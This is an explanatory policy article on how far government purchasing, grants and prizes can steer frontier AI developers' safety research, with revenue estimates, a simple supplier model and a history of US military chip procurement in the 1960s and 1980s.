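# How far government purchasing can steer AI safety research and development

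## What government purchasing is and why its budget might limit it

Public procurement is the purchase of goods, services or research by a government body under a contract. Governments buy roads, uniforms, vaccines and software this way, and they also buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including models from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI. A government can attach terms to what it buys, so some policy writers see procurement as a way to get these companies to do more AI safety research without a new law. But governments may be small customers of these companies, and a small customer does not usually decide what its supplier researches.

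### How a government buys

Leila Doty and Lauren Sarkesian describe how American agencies make purchases in *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021). An agency identifies a need, publishes a request for proposals, takes bids until a closing date and signs a contract with the winner. Bidders must meet legal quality standards and any safety and performance requirements in the request. Until December 2018, the rules generally obliged agencies to take the lowest qualifying bid, even for information technology, so suppliers had little reason to offer more safety than the request required. A government that wants more safety can require it in a single request or in the procurement code that covers all requests.

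According to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), the US government most often buys AI as ordinary commercial software. The agency gets the same product as other customers, on commercial terms under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the federal rulebook for purchasing. Special requirements don't fit easily into this kind of purchase.

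### Five ways to direct research with money

The methods differ mainly in what triggers the payment and in who loses money if the research fails.

Under a research contract, the government pays a supplier to do specified research, whether or not it leads to a product. The government chooses the work and carries most of the risk. In pre-commercial procurement, a European variety, a public body pays several firms to compete through stages of research before it buys any product.

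A purchase condition is a requirement that a supplier must meet to win or keep a government contract. The government pays for the product, and the supplier funds any research it needs to qualify. In a typical proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that before buying AI services for health or defence, governments could require an audit by accredited auditors, at a stated level of assurance and for a stated range of risks.

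An advance market commitment is a binding promise, made before a product exists, to buy or subsidise it if it meets a stated specification. The government pays only if somebody succeeds, so firms and their investors carry the risk until then.

Prizes and grants also direct research, but they are not purchases. An inducement prize pays whoever reaches a target the sponsor set in advance. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) counts more than 1,300 that the US government has supported. The paper also gives 18 examples from various sponsors, of which 12 paid out in full, after a median of three years, and two ended without a winner. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggested rewards of millions or even billions of dollars for breakthroughs in AI safety, for instance in interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

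A grant is public money for research that the government does not buy for its own use. Grants can match private contributions. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) describes a scheme in which developers would put their own money into the safety projects they prefer, and the government would add to each project's funding by a formula that favours projects with many contributors.

### What counts as AI safety research

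AI safety research covers making AI systems do what their makers intend, testing them for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and preventing harm from them. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the idea that the field is about preventing or reducing harm from AI is ubiquitous among safety researchers. Its examples include an influential 2016 agenda, which focused on unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design, and Wikipedia's definition, which mentions misuse as well as accidents. The paper divides the research into non-empirical work on harms from AI, empirical work on understanding current systems, and empirical work on preventing or reducing the harm they do.

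*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides AI safety research into four areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems after deployment, and making society more resilient to failures and misuse.

Their text also separates research from the use of its results. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that in child safety the science is comparatively mature while adoption lags. A government purchase that requires the supplier to install a known safeguard may prevent harm without producing any research.

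### Why firms may do too little of it

A company that does safety research pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit, because some of the harm it could prevent falls on people who are not its customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that enables someone to make non-consensual intimate imagery, where the product's price does not reflect the psychological and social harm to victims. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that companies also have less reason to invest in safety when customers cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one.

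A developer's spending on safety also benefits its competitors. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, likens safety research to basic science, with high upfront costs and findings that spill over to others. Companies also share a reputation, because a disaster at one could ruin the whole industry, and no single company bears the full cost of that risk. Public benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do, have a similar problem. Once a developer has paid for a good one, anyone may use it, so *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) classes such benchmarks as public goods that private funders will undersupply.

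*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a game-theoretic model in which a single AI provider serves several competing firms. The provider decides how much data to collect for safety training, then bargains with each firm over an access fee. The firms add their own safety training and compete for consumers. The provider's safety work benefits every firm, but the provider recovers only the share of that gain it can negotiate in fees.

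In Tsoy's analysis, if the firms pay by subscription and still do some safety training themselves, the provider's safety data amount to φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the quantity that would maximise total industry profits. Here φ is the provider's bargaining power and ρ measures how well its data transfer to the firms' own tasks; both lie between 0 and 1. Setting each to one half, for illustration, gives a quarter of the industry optimum. The firms that buy the AI model generally invest more in safety than the industry optimum because of competition. The analysis covers everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, but not catastrophes.

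The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described the empirical evidence on underinvestment in safety as scarce. Anthropic, a frontier developer, estimated that about 6 percent of its research computing power went to safety. As *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes, the estimate rests on best-effort labels for a single week, and a low percentage does not prove that the share should be higher.

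### The spending-limit argument

Suppose that firms do underinvest and that a government wants to correct this through what it buys. The spending-limit argument holds that it can do so only in proportion to what it spends:

1. A buyer influences a company's research only through what it pays the company.
2. Governments pay a small share of AI companies' income.
3. So governments can steer only a little of these companies' research.

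The claim about income can be checked by accounting, which the next section does. Most of the disagreement is over the claim about influence.

The argument that a government's budget limits its influence looks roughly right for research contracts and grants. A government that pays for ten researchers gets the work of ten, but adds only six if the company would have employed four of them anyway. Economists use the word additionality for the research or product change that would not have happened without the public money or contract. The amount paid can therefore overstate the government's influence. It can also understate it, when a purchase changes products sold to other customers or affects firms that did not sell to the government. These effects are called spillovers, and the main objections to the argument all depend on them or on money that the government never pays out.

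One objection is that when the government buys a commercial model, the conditions in its contract can also change what hospitals and households receive. A company that sells a single model to everyone may find it cheaper to change that model than to maintain two. Doty and Sarkesian expect better purchasing rules to influence the largest technology companies in this way. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) similarly says that requirements set by the US Defense Department, the federal government's biggest technology buyer, can become de facto rules outside military systems.

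Government approval may also serve as a credential. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes uncertainty about AI risk as a major barrier to adoption by large companies. If a product has passed an official test, these companies have some basis for judging its risk. The usual precedent is cybersecurity. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* that the US government's position as a major customer made its cybersecurity framework the "de facto standard" for governments and industries worldwide. Its source is a summary of comments sent to the agency that wrote the framework. Such comments are decent evidence that people use the framework, but weak evidence that government purchasing is the reason.

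A promise to buy can also draw in private money, because firms that expect a large order, including those that end up losing it, will spend their own capital on research to win it. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) applies the same reasoning to testing, arguing that local evaluators have a reason to build capacity if each major public purchase of AI requires an independent evaluation.

Finally, a government can hurt a firm by refusing to deal with it. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security (Tillipman 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). Such a label would probably compel other parts of the federal government to suspend or end their use of the company's services, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, so the firm would lose far more than one defence contract. Private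 firms that sell to the government might also drop the supplier.

### A model of the supplier's choice

Whether a supplier meets a purchase condition in its main product depends on what it stands to gain. Let C be the yearly cost of complying, G the profit on the firm's government sales, and E the extra profit that compliance earns from everyone else. The firm complies if G + E is at least C. E is positive when approval works as a credential, and negative when customers leave because the safer product is, for example, slower or turns down more requests.

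The firm may also be able to build a separate version for the government at a cost S. If compliance earns nothing elsewhere and S is less than C, the firm builds the separate version and leaves its main product unchanged. If compliance would earn E elsewhere, the firm gives up E by leaving its main product unchanged, so the separate version is worthwhile only if S is less than C − E.

The reasoning follows *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of how companies respond to European Union rules. A company first decides whether to stay in the European market, then whether to sell one compliant product worldwide or maintain two versions. A government buyer is in a weaker position than a regulator because its conditions cover only its own orders, not every sale in its territory. The cost of a second version depends on which part of the system has to change. A requirement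 that affects the foundations of a model forces the company to split its development early and duplicate a lot of work. Adding a disclaimer at the start of a conversation for one group of users costs almost nothing.

The European Commission estimated that the EU's AI Act, as proposed in 2021, would add 6 to 10 percent to the cost of developing a high-risk system. An earlier study for the Commission put the increase at up to 17 percent. Both figures predate the final law.

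This example uses invented annual figures. A government pays a developer $50 million to use its model, of which $20 million is profit. The government then requires its suppliers to pass independent tests for dangerous behaviour. To pass with its main product, the developer must do $60 million of new research. Other customers would value the result and bring in an extra $50 million of profit. If the tests cover how the developer trained the model, a separate government version would mean training a second model for $80 million. If a filter on the government's copy is enough to pass, the separate version would cost $5 million.

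| Invented figures, $ million a year | Tests examine training | A filter is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a separate version, S | 80 | 5 |
| Gain from changing the main product, G + E − C | 10 | 10 |
| Gain from building a separate version, G − S | −60 | 15 |
| Gain from refusing the contract | 0 | 0 |
| What the developer does | Changes the main product | Builds the separate version |
| Research that follows | 60 | At most 5 |

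When the tests examine training, the condition leads the developer to do 60 of research, although the government pays only 50, for a product it wanted anyway. The other customers' 50 would not have covered the cost, so the developer does the research only because of the government's business. If those customers had been willing to pay 65 for a tested model with or without a government contract, the developer would have done the research regardless, and the additionality would be zero. The example also assumes that the whole cost of compliance is research. If 55 of the 60 were spent on documentation and legal review, the condition would cost the same but produce only 5 of research.

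When a filter is enough, everything else stays the same and the government gets a filter. Other customers carry on with the old model.

Together, the two comparisons show that a firm will build a condition into its main product only if the condition's cost, C, is at most E plus the smaller of G and S. For the training tests, that limit is 50 + 20, or 70. The 50 in this sum is E, not the government's budget, which also happens to be 50. The budget affects the limit only through the profit the developer makes on the contract. If the developer's costs fell and its profit on the same contract rose to 40, the limit would rise to 90 with no extra government spending. If a government paid a supplier 500 but only covered its costs, there would be no profit for the government to threaten to withdraw.

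If exclusion means that refusing also costs the firm a profit L from other customers, G + L replaces G. With L at 200, the limit in the training case rises from 70 to 130. It does not reach 270, because above 130 the developer would rather pay 80 for a second model. Raising L further would not raise the limit, because the developer could still build a separate version.

Tsoy's results for regulation are similar. Subsidies for safety need public funds. Mandatory audits raise safety investment without public funds, but they reduce company profits, and a standard that is too strict can drive the provider out of the market.

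The budget can still be a limit if suppliers raise their prices. A supplier with strong bargaining power may add C to its bill, and then the government pays for the research after all. The supplier may also doubt that the government would walk away. "They need the AI companies," Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, told Axios. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that some frontier developers do not sell to government agencies at all. For them G is zero, and a condition affects them only if other customers start asking for the same thing. Small suppliers have a different problem, because much of C is the same whatever the size of the contract. Moreira Tomei and colleagues warn that compliance costs can keep new firms out.

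The model also assumes that the government can tell whether a supplier has complied. Audits are expensive, and CSET recommends choosing which systems to audit based on their risk. Without a check, a supplier only has to appear to comply, and the cost of doing so may be well below C, the cost of actually complying. Doty and Sarkesian cite a biometric recognition system that US Customs and Border Protection bought from an outside vendor. The agency could not explain the system's failure rates because the vendor treated the technology as proprietary.

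## How large governments are as customers for AI and as funders of safety research

The claim that governments provide only a small share of AI companies' income is easiest to check for Anthropic, because it had to disclose its finances before listing on Nasdaq in November 2026. Contracts with government agencies make up less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to the company's draft prospectus as reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives revenue of $4.59 billion for 2025. If the percentage refers to that year, agencies paid Anthropic less than $46 million.

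In the first nine months of 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and the five largest accounted for about 25 percent. Only about 250 customers had generated $10 million or more over the previous year. A government that spent $40 million would add little to Anthropic's revenue, but if its agencies bargained as one buyer, it would be among the company's few hundred largest customers.

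The prospectus figure may also leave out some government purchases. Anthropic made 47 percent of its 2025 sales, about $2.16 billion, through the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google, which collect customers' payments on its behalf, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). It isn't clear whether an agency's purchase of Anthropic's model Claude through these platforms counts as a government contract. If agencies made 5 percent of the platform purchases, for example, and the prospectus figure omits all of them, government sales would be $108 million higher, and the government share could be as high as 3.4 percent.

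Anthropic gave a larger number in court. According to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, the company's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from public-sector customers in 2026. More than $150 million of recurring revenue depended on existing and expected Defense Department contracts. Ramasamy was supporting a lawsuit against a Pentagon ban, so he had reason to stress the potential losses, and his total may include sales to defence contractors. Even so, $500 million is only 2.6 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its March 2026 pace, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) put at $19 billion.

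### Run rates and booked revenue

Bloomberg's $19 billion figure is a run rate, which is a company's revenue over a recent period, often a month, scaled up to a full year. When a company grows fast, its run rate can be far from its booked revenue, which is what it actually earned over the year. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion but booked about half of that for the year, because its revenue was much lower in earlier months.

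Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is an annual rate of $67.8 billion. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts revenue for the twelve months to September at only $35 billion.

A government that paid Anthropic a steady $100 million a year would account for 2.2 percent of its booked revenue in 2025, 1.1 percent of its run rate at the end of that year, and 0.15 percent of its annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the decline in share comes from Anthropic's growth. But comparing last year's government payments with this month's run rate makes governments look like smaller customers than they were.

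OpenAI has not published the share of its revenue that comes from governments. Its audited revenue for 2025 was reportedly $13.07 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, traces that figure to the journalist Ed Zitron and says the Financial Times verified it. The only figure for October 2026 is a run rate of $50 billion, which an unnamed source gave to Reuters, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Individual contracts are the best available evidence of what the US government pays OpenAI.

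### What the Pentagon's $200 million agreements committed

In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. A ceiling is the most a buyer may spend under a contract, while an obligation is the amount it has legally committed. Payments come later, and an agency can cancel part of an obligation before paying it.

The Defense Department obligated just under $2 million, or 1 percent of the ceiling, when it announced its agreement with OpenAI (Breaking Defense, 2025). The agreement's entry in HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, still showed $2.0 million in March 2026. By then an amendment had extended the agreement from June 2026 to June 2027 and raised its potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999.

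Two million dollars is 0.015 percent of OpenAI's reported revenue for 2025. The full $200 million, paid in a single year, would have been 1.5 percent, which would still not make the Pentagon a major customer. The headline figure of $200 million could overstate OpenAI's income from this agreement a hundredfold. OpenAI announced another agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, so these figures do not cover everything the Pentagon buys from it.

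Officials sometimes confuse ceilings with obligations. GovWin IQ's *Defense and Aerospace Contracting is Poised for Future Growth* describes eight State Department awards whose ceilings were also entered as obligations. The department later corrected the error and cancelled all but $70,800 of those obligations.

### Total federal spending on AI

The federal total shows the same gap between what contracts could be worth and what agencies have committed to spend. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) found 1,743 new contracts between September 2023 and March 2026 whose descriptions mention artificial intelligence, with a potential value of $91.8 billion. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion of this, about 8 percent. Much of the potential value is in contracts under which the government prices each order separately, and most of those orders may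 never be placed. The Defense Department accounts for 98.9 percent of the potential value.

The $7.2 billion averages about $2.9 billion a year over two and a half years. GAO's *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025 (interactive dashboard)* (2026) puts all federal contract commitments in fiscal 2025 at about $793 billion, so AI made up less than half a percent of federal purchasing.

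Searching contract descriptions for a phrase misses AI software that an agency bought under another name and counts the whole of a contract in which AI is a minor part. GovWin IQ's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) counted $5.6 billion of AI obligations over three fiscal years, or almost $1.9 billion a year. The earlier edition of the study by Denford and colleagues found $675 million for January 2022 to September 2023, or about $400 million a year. GovWin found growth of 6 percent over its three years, whereas Denford and colleagues found that obligations rose more than tenfold between the last two editions of their study, although the latest covers a longer period.

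Who receives the money matters more for the spending-limit argument. If all $2.9 billion a year had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, it would have equalled 16 percent of their combined revenue in 2025. But Denford and colleagues report that large established vendors dominate the contracts, and the newcomers they named in 2024 were the contractors Booz Allen Hamilton, Palantir and Accenture Federal Services. Some of these firms may pay frontier developers for models, but no public figure shows how much. The 16 percent is therefore an upper limit, and the real share is very probably well below it.

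### What a near-free price does to the buyer's position

Frontier developers also supply the US government with AI for almost nothing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the federal government's central purchasing agency, announced that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). OpenAI would have collected $441 if all 441 federal agencies had accepted. Anthropic matched the price within days. Google and xAI charged between 42 and 47 cents, and Microsoft offered its Copilot assistant free for a year (정, 2026, *오픈AI, 美 정부기관에 AI 모델 50% 할인 공급키로*).

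At prices like these, a government's share of a company's revenue is a poor measure of how much it uses the product. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reports OpenAI's claim that more than a million government employees already had access. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* gives the normal licence fee as $15 per user a month. At that rate, a million licences would cost $180 million a year, or 1.4 percent of the company's 2025 revenue, though agencies would probably have bought fewer at full price.

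A government that buys AI for $1 per agency has almost no payment to withhold. At that price, the supplier's profit on government sales (G in the earlier model) is negative, because the company still has to pay for the computing. If an official asked for $60 million of new safety research as a condition of such a deal, the company could save money by withdrawing the offer.

The buyer may also come to depend on the product. The GSA says it arranged the trial deals because agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy purchase. During a trial, staff build their work around a product, and replacing it then takes time and retraining. OpenAI's $1 price ended on 30 September 2026. Under the new agreement, which runs to the end of 2028, agencies pay half the standard price for what they use. An agency that has spent a year adapting to ChatGPT may find it hard to refuse the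 new terms.

On the other hand, a company that sells below cost wants something in return, and the government can withhold it. Ramasamy told the court that Anthropic projected multiple billions of dollars in public-sector business within five years. G in the model should therefore include expected future profit. Suppose a developer loses $20 million a year on a near-free deal and sees a one-in-four chance that the deal will lead to a profit of $200 million a year. Ignoring the delay, the deal is worth $30 million a year to the developer (a quarter of $200 million, minus the $20 million loss), so the developer might accept a safety condition that costs less than that.

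Competition also helps the buyer, because an agency that can get several assistants for under a dollar loses little by dropping one, at least until its staff depend on it. OpenAI's new agreement has no minimum order or spending commitment, as the GSA notes, so agencies can leave without a penalty. The agreement also incorporates the GSA's AI terms, which are meant to protect government data. So a government can attach conditions even to a heavily discounted product, though accepting data-handling terms presumably costs OpenAI much less than meeting a demand for new research would.

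The government can also cause a supplier losses well beyond its own orders. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, estimated in the same lawsuit that the Pentagon's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars. If agencies accounted for less than 1 percent of Anthropic's $33.24 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, they paid it less than about $332 million, and a loss of $2 billion would be more than six times that. Rao was making a case to a judge, and Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, though how much it would have grown without the ban is unknown. If Rao was even roughly right, the government's share of a supplier's revenue greatly understates what losing the government's approval can cost that supplier.

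A government's bargaining position is probably strongest early on, when a company hopes for much larger sales and agencies do not yet depend on its product. What the government gains then depends on what it asks for. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Gives US Agencies 50% Off Models, Ending $1 Per Year Deal* (2026), OpenAI's $1 price was the steepest technology discount the GSA had ever negotiated. The GSA might instead have accepted a smaller discount and asked for more testing.

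### Governments as funders of safety research

So far the comparison has been between government spending and AI companies' total revenue, most of which has nothing to do with safety research. A government that wants more safety research might care more about its share of the funding for that research.

No reliable total exists for government funding of AI safety research, because governments do not use a common definition and military programmes often fund similar work under names such as reliability or assurance. The main figures that governments have announced give a rough starting point. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced models, reports funding of £66 million a year. In 2024 Canada budgeted C$50 million over five years for an institute of its own, and the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American one. Britain's Advanced Research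 and Invention Agency allotted £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme. If that programme spends its money over four years, the four sources total roughly $125 million a year.

These figures are budgets, so, like contract ceilings, they may exceed what is actually spent, and some of the money pays for administration and policy work. The list also leaves out the European Union, China, Japan and most university grants. Halving $125 million for a low estimate and doubling it for a high one gives a range of about $60 million to $250 million.

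Philanthropic spending is just as hard to add up. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, offered $40 million in a single call for technical safety research. The AI Safety Fund, which several frontier developers and philanthropists set up in 2023, started with a little over $10 million. All such giving, including the fund, plausibly totals $50 million to $200 million a year, but this estimate is closer to a guess than the one for public spending.

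The range may soon be too low because of Anthropic's listing. The co-founders own about 10 percent of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, and some employees have pledged shares to charity. If 0.1 percent of the co-founders' stake went to safety research, the resulting $150 million would exceed the $125 million of public money identified above. But the co-founders cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year, and nobody knows how much of the charitable money will go to safety research.

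The largest unknown is how much companies spend on safety research, because frontier developers do not publish those budgets in dollars. Anthropic estimates that about 6 percent of its research computing power went to safety, which allows a rough calculation. The company spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. That is a pace of at least $14.6 billion a year, but much of it pays for running models for customers. If research accounts for between a quarter and three quarters of the total, Anthropic's safety research uses about $220 million to $660 million of computing a year, before any salaries. Companies may also label as safety some work that they would have done anyway to make their products reliable.

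The low estimate of company spending in the table below includes only Anthropic's $220 million. The high estimate assumes that three developers spend about $660 million each. The left column combines the assumptions that make the public share smallest, and the right column combines those that make it largest.

| $ million a year | Smallest public share | Largest public share |
|---|---|---|
| Public money | 60 | 250 |
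| Philanthropy and the AI Safety Fund | 200 | 50 |
| Frontier developers | 2,000 | 220 |
| Public share, leaving developers out | 23% | 83% |
| Public share, counting developers | 3% | 48% |

Among funders of safety research outside AI companies, governments are clearly important and may provide most of the money. Once company spending is included, the government share could range from trivial to nearly half. Better data on company spending would narrow that range more than better data on government spending.

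Another $100 million of government spending on Anthropic's services would add 0.3 percent to the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, while the same amount spent on safety research would increase the estimated public total by 80 percent. Governments do seem to provide a small share of AI companies' income, perhaps 3 percent or less for Anthropic, but that does not mean they can fund only a small share of safety research. The estimated $125 million of public money for this research, from three countries together, is less than 0.02 percent of what the US government alone committed to contracts in fiscal 2025.

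## Computer chips bought for missiles and spacecraft

In the early 1960s the US government bought nearly every integrated circuit that American firms made, mostly for missiles and spacecraft. By the mid-1980s the military made up about 7 percent of the market, and the Pentagon was spending almost a billion dollars on a programme to get better chips for its weapons. The government had much more influence on research in the first period than in the second, which is what we would expect if market share determines how far a buyer can steer research. But the two efforts also differed in other ways that could explain this.

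### The government as first customer

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines several transistors and their connections in one piece of silicon. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented it in 1958 and 1959, but private buyers were sceptical. IBM, then the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm, decided not to use integrated circuits in its new 360 series of computers. Slomovic's history of the industry for the RAND Corporation, *Anteing Up* (1988), credits two government decisions with bringing the chips into large-scale production. In 1962 NASA announced that it would use them in the prototype of the Apollo guidance computer, which would steer astronauts to the Moon. Soon afterwards the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of Minuteman II, a nuclear missile.

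Slomovic reproduces figures that the economist John Tilton published in 1971. The government amounts for 1962 to 1964 are Tilton's estimates, and the last column is the difference between the first two.

| Year | All chip shipments, $ million | To the federal government, $ million | Government share | To other customers, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 1 |
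| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 6 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 22 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 70 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 130 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 197 |

The government's purchases rose almost thirtyfold, but its share fell by nearly two thirds because other customers' purchases grew even faster. Over the first three years, the government spent only $54 million to buy 89 percent of all the chips.

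Apollo bought a smaller share of chips than popular accounts suggest. The Computer History Museum's *1962* gives a total of 200,000 chips and a price of $20 to $30 for those in the Apollo computer, or $4 million to $6 million in all. FedTech (2019), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the programme bought a million or more chips, about 60 percent of American production from 1962 to 1967. Shipments over those years came to $516 million, so if a million chips had been 60 percent of production, the average chip would have cost about $310. The 60 percent may be a garbled version of the share bought by all federal agencies together in the period, which was 56 percent by value.

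If the museum's figures are right, Apollo accounted for only 3 or 4 percent of the value of chip shipments up to about 1965, and most of the government's share came from other projects. The museum still calls the Apollo computer the largest user of chips until Minuteman overtook it at about that time.

### How early orders lowered costs

Slomovic, drawing on work by the economist Richard Levin, describes several ways government orders helped chipmakers. Agencies paid high prices for the first units, which gave firms a reason to set up production before private demand appeared. They also paid as work progressed, which reduced firms' risk. The large orders gave firms manufacturing experience, which mattered a great deal because most early chips were defective.

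Making a chip takes many steps, and a flaw at any of them can ruin it. The yield is the proportion of chips that work at the end. In Levin's example of a typical mature product, 80 percent of chips survive silicon processing, 40 percent of those pass the first electrical test, 90 percent of those survive assembly and 90 percent of those pass the final test. Multiplying these rates gives a yield of 26 percent. For a new product, the corresponding rates are 70, 20, 85 and 75 percent, and the yield is 9 percent. The mature line gets almost three times as many working chips from the same amount of silicon, but the two products are different kinds of chip, so not all of the gap comes from experience.

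Prices fell as firms produced more. For one type of memory chip in the 1970s, the price per bit fell by 32 percent each time total production to date doubled. At that rate, if firms had made 100,000 of a chip, an order for 700,000 more would double the total three times and cut the price by 69 percent. If they had already made 10 million, the same order would cut the price by only 4 percent. The 32 percent fall also reflects other changes, such as larger silicon wafers and cheaper labour abroad, so it overstates the effect of experience alone. Even so, an early order can lower costs far more than a later one of the same size.

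Military requirements also encouraged firms to make chips more reliable. A 1952 study found that 60 percent of the Navy's electronic equipment was not working satisfactorily because of problems with vacuum tubes, the glass devices that transistors replaced. The services wanted parts that rarely failed, even in extreme temperatures and under radiation, and they told manufacturers in detail how the parts performed. Fairchild's own endurance tests up to 1964 recorded five failures in the first 6.7 million hours of operation and three in the next 26.3 million. The failure rate fell by about 85 percent, though eight failures are too few for a precise figure.

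The government also had a policy of second-sourcing, under which another firm learned to make the same chip in case the first could not deliver. The policy spread manufacturing knowledge between competitors. New firms often welcomed it, because customers were more willing to adopt an unfamiliar chip if a large, established company could supply it too.

### What firms had already invented

The orders did not fund the invention of the integrated circuit. Jack Kilby built the first working one at Texas Instruments without government funding. Robert Noyce of Fairchild then saw that the planar process, which his company had developed for mass-producing transistors, could turn it into a commercial product.

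Meanwhile, the armed services were funding other ways to make electronics smaller. The Army spent $26 million between 1957 and 1963 on its Micromodule programme, mainly at the electronics company RCA. The Navy worked on circuits made from thin films, and the Air Force on what it called molecular electronics. The integrated circuit did not fit into any of these programmes. A 1977 study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Slomovic quotes, found that "substantially none of the major innovations in semiconductors" came directly from defence-sponsored projects.

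Military demand may still have influenced the inventors. Kilby knew that the government wanted smaller electronics, and Texas Instruments apparently had only military customers in mind for his circuit.

After Kilby's demonstration, the Air Force gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract to design and make silicon circuits for particular functions. In 1962 the company won a contract for custom Minuteman II circuits. The number of circuits was 22 according to the Computer History Museum's history and 13 according to another of the museum's pages. This money paid for turning an invention into products a missile could use.

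Private firms would probably have adopted integrated circuits eventually. Slomovic points out that computers would have grown too large and unreliable without them, and that the government may have brought the industry forward by only a few years. Other customers' purchases rose from $6 million in 1964 to $70 million in 1966. Military production may have made the chips cheap enough for these customers, but the technology was also improving for other reasons. IBM's decision is perhaps the best evidence that the private market would have moved more slowly without the government. The $54 million of early purchases therefore probably sped up progress by a few years, which is a large effect for that amount of money.

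### The Very High Speed Integrated Circuits programme

Makers of computers, calculators and cars soon bought chips in large numbers, and the military's share of American semiconductor sales fell from 50 percent in 1960 to 10 percent in 1979. The military wanted chips that could withstand radiation and extreme temperatures, and suppliers that would keep making the same chip for as long as a weapon was in service. Few commercial customers needed this, and chipmakers became less willing to provide it. By 1980 many new weapons contained chip technology ten or more years behind that in commercial products.

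The Pentagon started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) programme in March 1980 to close this gap. It paid for two generations of chips. The first was to have features as small as 1.25 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) and run at 25 megahertz, and the second 0.5-micron features and a speed of 100 megahertz. Smaller features allow more transistors on a chip. Nine companies did preliminary studies, six won contracts for the first generation in 1981, and three won contracts for the second in 1984.

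*Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990), the VHSIC Program Office's final report, puts the programme's funding at about $918 million. All federal purchases of integrated circuits from 1962 to 1968 came to $402 million, or about $1.3 billion in mid-1980s money, since consumer prices slightly more than tripled between the mid-1960s and the mid-1980s. The government therefore spent roughly the same amount in both periods, although it bought finished chips in the 1960s and paid mainly for development in the 1980s.

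GAO (1985), the audit office of the US Congress, found that the programme was late and far over its original estimate of $339 million. By December 1984 the contractors had produced only about half of the 29 planned types of first-generation chip. Initial estimates were a yield below 2 percent and a cost of about $5,000 per chip. The Pentagon had added $192 million to improve manufacturing, aiming for a 10 percent yield and a price of $500 by 1987. It projected that the price would fall to $1,500 without most of this help, so the extra money was meant to buy only the last part of the reduction.

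Another $148 million went to developers of 38 weapons and other military systems to try out the chips. The services had nominated more than 100 systems for these subsidies, but few developers would commit to the chips without a subsidy. GAO advised against spending a further $62.2 million on the subsidies. The Pentagon disagreed and did not follow the advice, and Congress moved to increase the funding, according to GAO's record of its recommendations.

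The contractors eventually made all 29 types, along with nine second-generation chips. Yields on the first-generation lines ranged from under 10 percent to over 70 percent. In the F-111D aircraft, a circuit board with the new technology cost $2,000 instead of $24,000, but in 1988 Slomovic found that no other system was receiving the new boards. Contractors blamed weapons managers, who did not want to risk their schedules on untried and expensive chips. The Program Office was more optimistic two years later and expected a radar processor for the F-16 fighter to enter production in 1991.

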